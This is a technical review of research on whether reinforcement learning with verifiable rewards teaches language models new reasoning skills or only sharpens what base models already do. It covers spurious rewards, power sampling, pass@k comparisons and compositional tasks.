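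*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the reward carries no useful information. It applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics and that had not undergone SFT. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points.

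A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the gain had to come from the model's existing habits and the way the algorithm changes them. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one update. A token at 90% can never reach that limit, because it would need a probability above 100%, while a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. The rule also limits decreases for both tokens. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the uneven limits favour tokens the model already prefers.

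One habit that became more common was writing Python code to work through a problem, even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training on spurious rewards, more than 90% included code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about eight points, so the switch to code can't by itself account for a gain of 21 points.

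Some of the rest may come from a poor starting score. Shao and colleagues report that the original model is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even irrelevant text can sometimes raise its accuracy a lot. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning has improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the score the original gets when its prompt includes a few worked examples. This is a sensible minimum, since adding examples requires no training.

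The effect also depends on the model. Spurious rewards did little for most of the Llama and OLMo models in Shao and colleagues' experiments and made some worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. That model almost never reasoned in code, so some other habit must have been involved.

Qwen may also have seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this literature to contamination, the presence of test material in pretraining text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. The 2025 AIME is a better check because its questions postdate the training data of all the models Shao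 and colleagues tested. Correct rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards on this exam, where the others changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

So a model can gain 20 points on a familiar benchmark without learning anything from the reward, which makes such a gain weak evidence of a new ability. Correct rewards helped more than random ones on the newer questions, but they don't guarantee better reasoning. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two combinatorial problems, including scheduling activities, and found that scores often rose because the models relied more on superficial rules of thumb.

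### Getting the improvement from the base model itself

Researchers can also test what training added by supplying the supposed addition from outside while leaving the base model's weights unchanged. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

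The researchers used patterns in a trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its answers into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the base model's internal activity that would make it take that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the trained model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the program used the trained model's activity to identify which kind of step should come next, then pushed the base model's activity in the matching direction.

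For four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from pretrained Qwen2.5 models, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement on average while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions, it recovered about 11%. The fairest comparison is at the largest size, where both kinds of training started from the same pretrained model and ended with similar scores. At that size, the hybrid recovered 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and 15% of the improvement from SFT. This fits the idea that training on a stronger model's solutions can add behaviours, while training on a model's own attempts mostly reorganises the behaviours it already has.

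The evidence is weaker for the larger models and harder problems. On GSM8K, the hybrid nearly matched the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, with 95.5% against 97.2%, but on the two sets of competition problems it recovered only 49% to 60% of the improvement for the two largest such models. The hybrid also got more from the trained model than the timing of reasoning steps. Venhoff and colleagues found the directions by adjusting them until the base model's next tokens resembled the trained model's, so the directions may contain some of what reinforcement learning taught. Random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the learned ones matter, but this doesn't establish that the base model already knew how to use every step.

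Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to sharpen that distribution directly, without using the trained model. They sampled each complete answer with a probability proportional to $p_0(y)^\alpha$, usually with $\alpha = 4$. This "power sampling" makes likely answers much more likely and unlikely ones much rarer. It uses no reward or answer key.

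Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. If beginning A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and beginning B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each, then at a temperature of one quarter the two beginnings have weights of $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, and the model picks B about 84% of the time. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 gives them weights of $0.4^4$ and $3 \times 0.2^4$, so it picks A about 84% of the time. It therefore favours a first step that leads to one likely solution over a first step that leads to several less likely ones.

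Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or discards the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. After ten rewrites, it moves to the next block.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling, and 78.5% after GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the GRPO model's training material, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. The base model already assigned high probability to the GRPO model's answers, as one would expect if training had sharpened its distribution.

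In some respects, the comparison makes power sampling look better than it is. Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 69.0%, two-thirds of the way from ordinary sampling to GRPO. The largest win over GRPO came with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already had SFT. GRPO hardly changed that model's MATH-500 score and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so outperforming GRPO there is weak evidence for power sampling. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) has since reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

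Power sampling only makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely. Like the chess model playing at a low temperature, it fails when those answers are wrong, which probably happens more often on harder problems.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues tested several of these explanations on the same model and the same hard problems. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base, which had been through pretraining but no SFT. They gave each version 16 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 10.00% to 19.32%.

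Power sampling brought no consistent gain on these problems. It scored 10.00% on the 2022–2024 papers, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 paper it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely token did about as well, at 13.33%. A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling on both papers tested. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling helped all three base models tested, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Karan and Du's figure is much higher partly because they measured from a lower starting point, unsharpened sampling, while Zhang and colleagues measured from sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

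The researchers then built a decoder that compares the two models' most likely next tokens at every position. When the tokens match, the decoder samples from the base model. When they differ, it uses the trained model's most likely token. The decoder used the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions, but it reached 18.44% accuracy and recovered 90.5% of the gain (with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%).

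Every answer this decoder wrote began with "Alright", because the trained model had learned to start that way. When the researchers made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest on its own, it recovered 35% of the gain.

| Method on the 120 AIME problems | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
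| The same opening, then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The 35% figure is rough, because the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and forcing the slightly longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%. But some effect is plausible. *Echo Chamber* found something similar, where a change of format came with a large rise in accuracy. An opening can lead the model into a style of writing that often accompanies careful solutions in its pretraining text.

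The later tokens contributed more. With the same opening, borrowing them from the trained model added another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). A simple rule could not easily replace these tokens. The trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, usually before checking something, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted the word at fixed kinds of position, accuracy fell to 4.48%. Pausing to check seems to help when something needs checking but otherwise to interrupt sound reasoning. This is compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' view that models learn when to use a step, though most of the borrowed tokens weren't pauses. In a sample of 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

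These results count against the kind of sharpening Karan and Du tested, in which training only exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. Where the trained and base models favour different tokens, lowering the base model's temperature would only put the trained model's choice further behind. Power sampling could still favour that token if it led to one confident solution, but power sampling brought no consistent gain on these problems. Using the base model's favourite tokens at the same positions recovered much less of the gain from training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling also departs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain decision points. Both methods therefore seem to act on a few uncertain choices, but reinforcement learning has information from the reward about which choices lead to correct answers.

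A broader version of the sharpening view could still be true. Random sampling from the base model may sometimes produce the tokens that the trained model usually produces, in which case training would only have made those tokens more frequent. The power-sampling test also has a weakness, because its approximation may have worked badly on long answers. Under power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more answers ended in repetition.

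The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning gave the model a wholly new way of reasoning. The base model wrote 96% of the text and still reached the right answers nearly as often as the trained model, which it could hardly have done if the trained model's methods were foreign to it. It must have been able to continue from each token taken from the trained model and do most of the algebra itself.

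Still, the 4% figure may understate the trained model's contribution. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so about 250 tokens per answer came from the trained model. A competent student given 250 well-placed hints could write a proof he would never have found alone. Most of the trained model's tokens were probably trivial, but nobody has counted how many were decisive.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models over 256 attempts per problem. The trained model lost its advantage, solving 61.4% of problems at least once against the base model's 61.6%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had already reported this pattern. The decoder that combined the two models solved 67.5%, a lead that is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. The trained model's choices may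 therefore be more useful than its own results over many attempts suggest. Training had also made its answers more alike, with about 3 different openings among 16 answers compared with nearly 16 for the base model, and the combined decoder kept more of the variety. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the decoder found reasoning the base model lacks, because 256 attempts can't reveal everything a model can write.

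## Testing for new abilities by giving both models many attempts

Researchers in this debate mainly test for new abilities by giving a base model and its trained version many attempts at the same problems. They then compare pass@k, the share of problems each model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes rare successes more frequent, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. A base model that catches up over 256 attempts, for example, may have had the ability all along. If training adds abilities, the trained model should keep solving problems that the base model never solves.

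The best-known version of this test comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University. As the number of attempts grew, the base model usually caught up with the model trained by reinforcement learning and then solved more problems than it did. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what that result means.

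### Curves that cross

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues used base models that had been pretrained but had no supervised fine-tuning (SFT): Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared these with versions that other researchers had trained on GSM8K and on a set of competition problems, using GRPO and rewarding only the final answer. They also tested two trained models with unusually good AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming and for questions about images, the base models had already had SFT, because reinforcement learning tends to be unstable in those areas when it directly follows pretraining.

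The researchers gave both models in each pair the same prompt without worked examples, set the temperature to 0.6 and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They sampled 128 answers per problem from each model on most of the larger mathematics sets and 1,024 on small sets such as the 2024 AIME.

The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models improved faster with more attempts and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. On the AIME, a trained model's lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared with enough attempts.

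Curves cross like this when training makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 47.5%, compared with 15.5% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

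The lists of solved problems fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

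| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

These numbers don't quite support the paper's claim that base models do better on every benchmark when $k$ is large. On MATH-500, after 150 training steps, the model solved more problems than its base within 256 attempts. So did versions trained with five other algorithms, though the lead was never more than six problems out of 500. The decline with further training is harder to dismiss. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy on the unseen Omni-MATH problems rose by three percentage points, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by more than four.

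Part of the loss comes from less varied answers. In a separate test, the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. This helped a little, but the trained model still did worse than the base model.

### Are the trained model's answers already in the base model?

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how likely the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity. If a model gives the $T$ tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T$, each one taking the problem and the earlier tokens into account, the perplexity is

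$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 2 means the tokens were, on average, as unpredictable as coin tosses.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per model for each of two AIME problems. The base model assigned the trained model's answers low perplexities, similar to those of its own most typical answers. The researchers conclude that the base model already had every reasoning path the trained model uses.

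Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and an average over all tokens can hide a large difference in one important token. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains one token that supplies the idea needed to solve the problem, and the base model gives that token a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is only 1.4% higher than if the token had been certain, yet the base model would need about a million attempts to write it. Zhang and colleagues used a trained model for 4% of tokens and recovered most of its gain, which suggests that the important differences may well be concentrated in a few tokens.

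The contrast with distillation (SFT on a stronger model's solutions) is more convincing. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. So the test can detect when a model becomes able to solve more problems over many attempts, and a model of this size had room to improve in this way.

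But this wasn't a fair comparison of imitation and reward, because the distilled model learned from complete solutions by R1, a much larger model, while the model trained by reinforcement learning received only scores for its own attempts. R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what the distilled model learned by imitation may have originally come from reward.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

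AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model can often do better by narrowing the range. So a high pass@k on such an exam doesn't necessarily mean the model can solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read some of the answers. For each model, they checked the 25 GSM8K problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one sound solution to 24 for the base model and 23 for the trained model. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working. Of the hardest remaining problems each model had solved, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four out of six.

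It isn't always obvious whether reasoning counts as sound. The paper presents one base-model answer, hand-picked from 2,048 attempts, as an example of correct reasoning on a problem about the belongings of a town's 900 residents. After several false starts, the model arrives at the right equation. But it adds up four numbers to 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and it subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The method is correct, but the final answer of 73 is right only because the two mistakes cancel.

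*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before that answer, are correct. If 20 of 1,000 attempts reach the right answer but only two do so through sound reasoning, pass@100 is about 88% and CoT-Pass@100 is about 19%.

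The researchers applied the measure to Qwen2.5-32B, which had pretraining but no SFT, and to DAPO-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

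The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another mathematics competition, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed this to DAPO-32B's training, which used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains many physics problems with answers in other forms.

They also explain how a reward for final answers can improve the reasoning, even though nobody checks it. Suppose that a share $p$ of rollouts contains sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group of rollouts whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected GRPO advantages are

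$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these are about +1.46 and −0.36, so on average the update makes sound reasoning more likely. The improvement may be slow. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct answers still contained faulty reasoning.

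This is a good argument that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but it doesn't show that training creates new abilities. If the base model never reasons soundly about a problem, $p$ is zero and training has no sound rollout to reinforce. If $p$ is small but positive, the argument describes sharpening towards better reasoning that the base model could already produce.

The experiment also depends heavily on its judge, a language model with 8 billion weights that assessed each chain of thought several times. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 100 times. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of faulty solutions will then credit the model with at least one sound solution about 87% of the time. Wrong acceptances help whichever model guesses more, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. Wrong rejections of valid but untidy solutions could explain it, if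 the base model writes more of them. The researchers tried counting a solution as sound if the judge accepted it at least once, most of the time or every time, and the lead on the AIME remained. They also checked some verdicts by hand. However, they tested only one trained model, apart from intermediate versions from their own repeat of its training.

Yue and colleagues also found crossing curves in programming. Faulty reasoning doesn't explain those results, because an answer has to pass a whole set of unit tests.

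### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve ten problems and stop solving ten others without any change in its average score. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the two models question by question. It counts a question as kept if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the base model does.

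Their main example is ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. Its developers tried to keep its answers varied, for instance by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model, which they replaced from time to time. The base model had already been fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. According to the 2026 revision of the paper, the base model and the second version of ProRL both solved 2,388 questions. ProRL alone solved 48, only nine of them in mathematics, and the base model alone solved 175. Neither solved the remaining 793.

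Some questions will switch by luck. If each model has an even chance of solving a question within its budget, the question will count as gained a quarter of the time and as lost a quarter of the time, although the models are equally good at it. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses. If each of the 223 questions that switched had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split as uneven as 48 gains to 175 losses would practically never happen.

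Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in all eight comparisons, but the difference was not always convincing. For a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion weights, they counted 16 gains and 23 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger models mostly kept their base models' abilities and added very little.

The curves for individual tasks vary much more. Wu and colleagues tested the first version of ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In leg counting, it must add up the legs of a group of animals.

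| Task | Model | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | Base | 12% | 98% | 100% (2,048) |
| | Trained | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | Base | 0% | 41% | 90% (4,096) |
| | Trained | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| BoxNet, a planning puzzle | Base | 2% | 25% | 35% (16,384) |
| | Trained | 10% | 37% | 49% |
| Leg counting | Base | 4% | 40% | 40% (1,024) |
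| | Trained | 28% | 30% | 30% |

On the hard graph-colouring set, training turned occasional successes into nearly certain ones, as sharpening would. It probably did the same for networks with 20 points, since the base model's curve was still climbing steeply at 4,096 attempts. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain these successes, because the program checks the whole colouring, not just a final number.

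In leg counting, the trained model reached 30% on its second attempt and stayed there for the next thousand, so it had evidently settled on its answers. The base model kept finding new ones, though some of its late successes may be guesses, because the answers are small whole numbers. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. Averaged over five benchmarks, ProRL's choice of individual tokens became somewhat less predictable after training, but its final answers to each question became much more alike. Varied wording therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is exploring different solutions.

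BoxNet is the best candidate for a real gain. The trained model led by 11 points at 1,024 attempts and by 15 points at 16,384, so the base model shows no sign of catching up. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine steps it could already do separately. They also suggest that it may have taught the model to follow the strict data format the answer checker expects. They changed the prompts and made the checker accept many near misses in format, but some of the advantage from formatting could remain. ProRL had also trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles.

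Finally, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning and SFT to train separate copies of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K. With one attempt on Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and the SFT model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 55.2%, the base model 63.2%, and the SFT model 66.9%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four and raised it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

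The two methods used the same problems, but SFT trained the model on worked solutions it hadn't written, while reinforcement learning only gave it feedback on which of its own answers were right. The comparison still shows that more training on mathematics doesn't necessarily make a model lose solutions.

### A search agent and the trouble with sixteen attempts

Most of these studies used fairly small models that wrote each answer in one go. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger training runs would change the outcome, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may do more if a model can act, observe the result and act again. *KARL* (2026), a March report from Databricks AI Research, provides some evidence about such a model.

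KARL is an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, often dozens of times, and summarising its notes when they get too long. Its base model was GLM 4.5 Air, an openly released model that had already been fine-tuned. The researchers generated eight rollouts per question, discarded questions on which all the rollouts failed or all succeeded, and trained on the rest. They then repeated the process with the improved model, for up to three rounds in all.

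The researchers trained one version to write reports on biomedical questions. After three rounds, the best of its two attempts scored higher on average than the best of the base model's sixteen. The trained model led at every number of attempts they tested, with no sign that the base model would catch up if given more. They conclude that the training went beyond sharpening, and say that two attempts are enough for the trained model to solve problems that defeat the base model even with sixteen.

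That claim is too strong for this task. The score is the share of expected facts that a report contains, so a higher score means more complete reports, not necessarily newly solved problems. The larger difficulty is that sixteen attempts aren't many, since Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross only at tens or hundreds of attempts. In Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring puzzles with 20 points, the trained model solved 88% on its first attempt and 100% within 16. The base model solved 4% within 16 attempts, 76% within 2,048 and 90% within 4,096, so a test that stopped at 16 would have made the trained model's ability look completely new.

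A second experiment in *KARL* used questions with a single right answer that is hard to find. The base model failed some of these questions in all 16 attempts. The trained model, which had not been trained on them, solved 37.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. But the researchers selected these questions because the base model had failed them, and some of those failures were bad luck. A model with a 5% success rate on a question fails 16 attempts in a row about 44% of the time, and it has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16. Running the base model again on the same questions would show how much of the 37.2% came from training.

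*KARL* shows more about what the agent learned. The researchers tested the base and trained models in two separate roles, searching and summarising the notes. With the base model in both roles, the system scored 0.44. Using the trained model only to search raised the score to 0.46, and using it only to summarise raised it to 0.54. With the trained model in both roles, the score was 0.57. Most of the gain came from better summarising. Losing one detail can make a long search fail, so a modest improvement in a familiar skill may let a model finish searches it almost never finished before.

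### What repeated failure proves

Repeated failure can't show that a base model's success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the rate is $s$, the chance of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $s$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is 17% after 16 attempts without a success, about 0.3% after 1,024, and about 0.04% after 8,192, the number used in Wu and colleagues' largest mathematics tests. A model that fails 16 times might therefore still solve the same problem as often as one time in six.

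A model with a 0.3% success rate succeeds about once in 340 attempts, so a training run that gave the problem a few hundred rollouts could easily produce a success and reinforce it. A model could therefore fail all 1,024 attempts in a test and still improve through ordinary sharpening.

The limit also applies only to the sampling settings of the test. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled only from the most likely tokens at each step, which together made up 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a less likely token can never appear in such a test, whatever probability the model gives that answer. Yue and colleagues also tested at a temperature of 0.6 but trained their own models at 1.0, so the models could produce answers during training that were much rarer in the test.

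### What a convincing test would need

Giving both models the same number of attempts may not make the comparison fair, because one may use more computation per attempt. According to Wu and colleagues, DAPO-32B's answers to mathematics problems averaged 4,989 tokens, while its base model's averaged 1,426. The base model could therefore make about three and a half attempts with the computation that the trained model uses for one. ProRL training had the opposite effect, shortening answers from 10,422 tokens to 6,479. A good test would compare the models at equal numbers of attempts and again at equal computation, using the temperature that suits each model best. It would also use one batch of attempts to find problems that the base model fails and a fresh batch to compare the models, so that the base model's bad luck in the first batch doesn't count as a gain from training.

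Researchers need to check the solutions as well as the final answers. The easiest way is to choose tasks for which a program can check everything that matters, such as graph colouring, formal proofs or code with thorough tests. Otherwise, people should read a sample of the solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

Researchers also have to know what the base model saw in training. If an exam was published after the model's training data ends, the model can't have memorised the answers, but it may already have seen the methods. Invented tasks, such as a made-up grammar of rewrite rules, are a stricter test because researchers control which rules and examples the model has seen.

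The test also needs an imitation baseline that receives the same information as reinforcement learning. The SFT model in Wu and colleagues' comparison learned from outside solutions. In *KARL*, the imitating model learned from rollouts by two models that reinforcement learning had already improved. Combining several attempts raised the imitating model's score by 6.2 points on the two kinds of task it had trained on but by only 0.2 points on four others, while KARL improved on both groups. This favours reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show what the original model could have learned by imitating itself. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which imitates only the model's own successes, would show this if it used the same problems and the same number of rollouts.

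Lastly, the new ability should work on problems the model never trained on, preferably including different kinds of problem and not just new examples of the same puzzle. KARL's average single-attempt score on the four other kinds of search task rose from 51.2 to 53.7, so there was only a little transfer.

Suppose a base model fails 10,000 attempts at each of 100 new problems, and still fails after RFT. The version trained by reinforcement learning solves 30% of them on its first attempt, and a program confirms the solutions. No successes in a million attempts would put the base model's average success rate below three in a million, so reinforcement learning would have raised it at least 100,000-fold. The base model might still have had the ability all along, but a training run of ordinary size would have had almost no chance of finding it by sampling attempts at these problems.

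## The case that reinforcement learning builds new skills from old ones

Some researchers agree that reinforcement learning has to start from what a model can already do, but think it can still produce new skills. In their view, pretraining supplies the parts, such as single steps of algebra or short pieces of code, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to combine them into a procedure it did not carry out before. This is usually called composition, and researchers mostly test it with invented tasks.

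### What small gains on each step add up to

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it solves the problem only 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$). If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time. Making each step about 1.6 times as reliable therefore makes the model about 100 times as likely to solve the problem.

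The effect grows with the number of steps. With thirty steps, the same improvement takes the model from one success in about 4.5 million attempts to roughly one in five. The base model would almost certainly fail all 10,000 attempts in a test that allowed that many, so the trained model would seem to have a new ability, even though it only got better at steps it already got right more than half the time.

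Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that many new abilities after reinforcement learning arise because the model becomes more reliable at each step of a problem. In their example, training raises the success rate on each of a problem's five steps from 30% to 70%, so success on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to about 17%. They count a model as incapable of solving a problem if it fails all 128 attempts, and as capable if it succeeds at least one time in eight.

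The researchers tested this with four artificial systems of algebra. In one of them, the letters *a* to *g* stand for the digits 0 to 6, and the model has to add movements along a line written in base 7. "Forward *ad*" is 3 steps forward and "back *ef*" is 33 steps back, so together they make "back *ec*", or 30 steps back. The others involve the rotors of a cipher machine, knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and turns of a Rubik's Cube. The researchers applied GRPO to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, most of which had already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the models only on single operations and then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

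Of the problems that a base model had failed 128 times, 22.6% moved after training into the capable group, where the average success rate was about 60%. Bad luck in the first test can't explain this, because a model that succeeds one time in eight has less than a one in 20 million chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on single steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some operations they had previously mastered, presumably because the algorithm maximises the average reward and doesn't protect any particular skill.

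It is debatable whether this is a new skill. The threshold of 128 attempts is low, and a test of 1,024 would probably have detected the 0.24% success rate in the paper's own example. Wang and colleagues also concede that the training may not add any new knowledge. A pianist who plays each bar of a thirty-bar piece correctly 60% of the time can't perform the whole piece. After enough practice she can, but she still plays each bar the way she always did. Similarly, the model seems to have gained a new ability without learning a new method. To show that reinforcement learning teaches new methods, researchers need a case where the trained model does something its base model practically never did.

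### Teaching the functions and withholding the combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tried to create such a case. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

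In the first stage, the model solved problems with one function each while it could see the function's code. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the model received problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) without the code, and a reward for the right output. The researchers then tested it on combinations it hadn't practised in that stage, with up to eight nested functions.

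Reinforcement learning on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on anything longer. Training on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to around 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had trained on nothing longer than two.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, did not have this effect. The researchers used it to train another copy of the model on the same pairs, generating new answers after each round. That copy reached 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples, compared with 64% and 27% after reinforcement learning.

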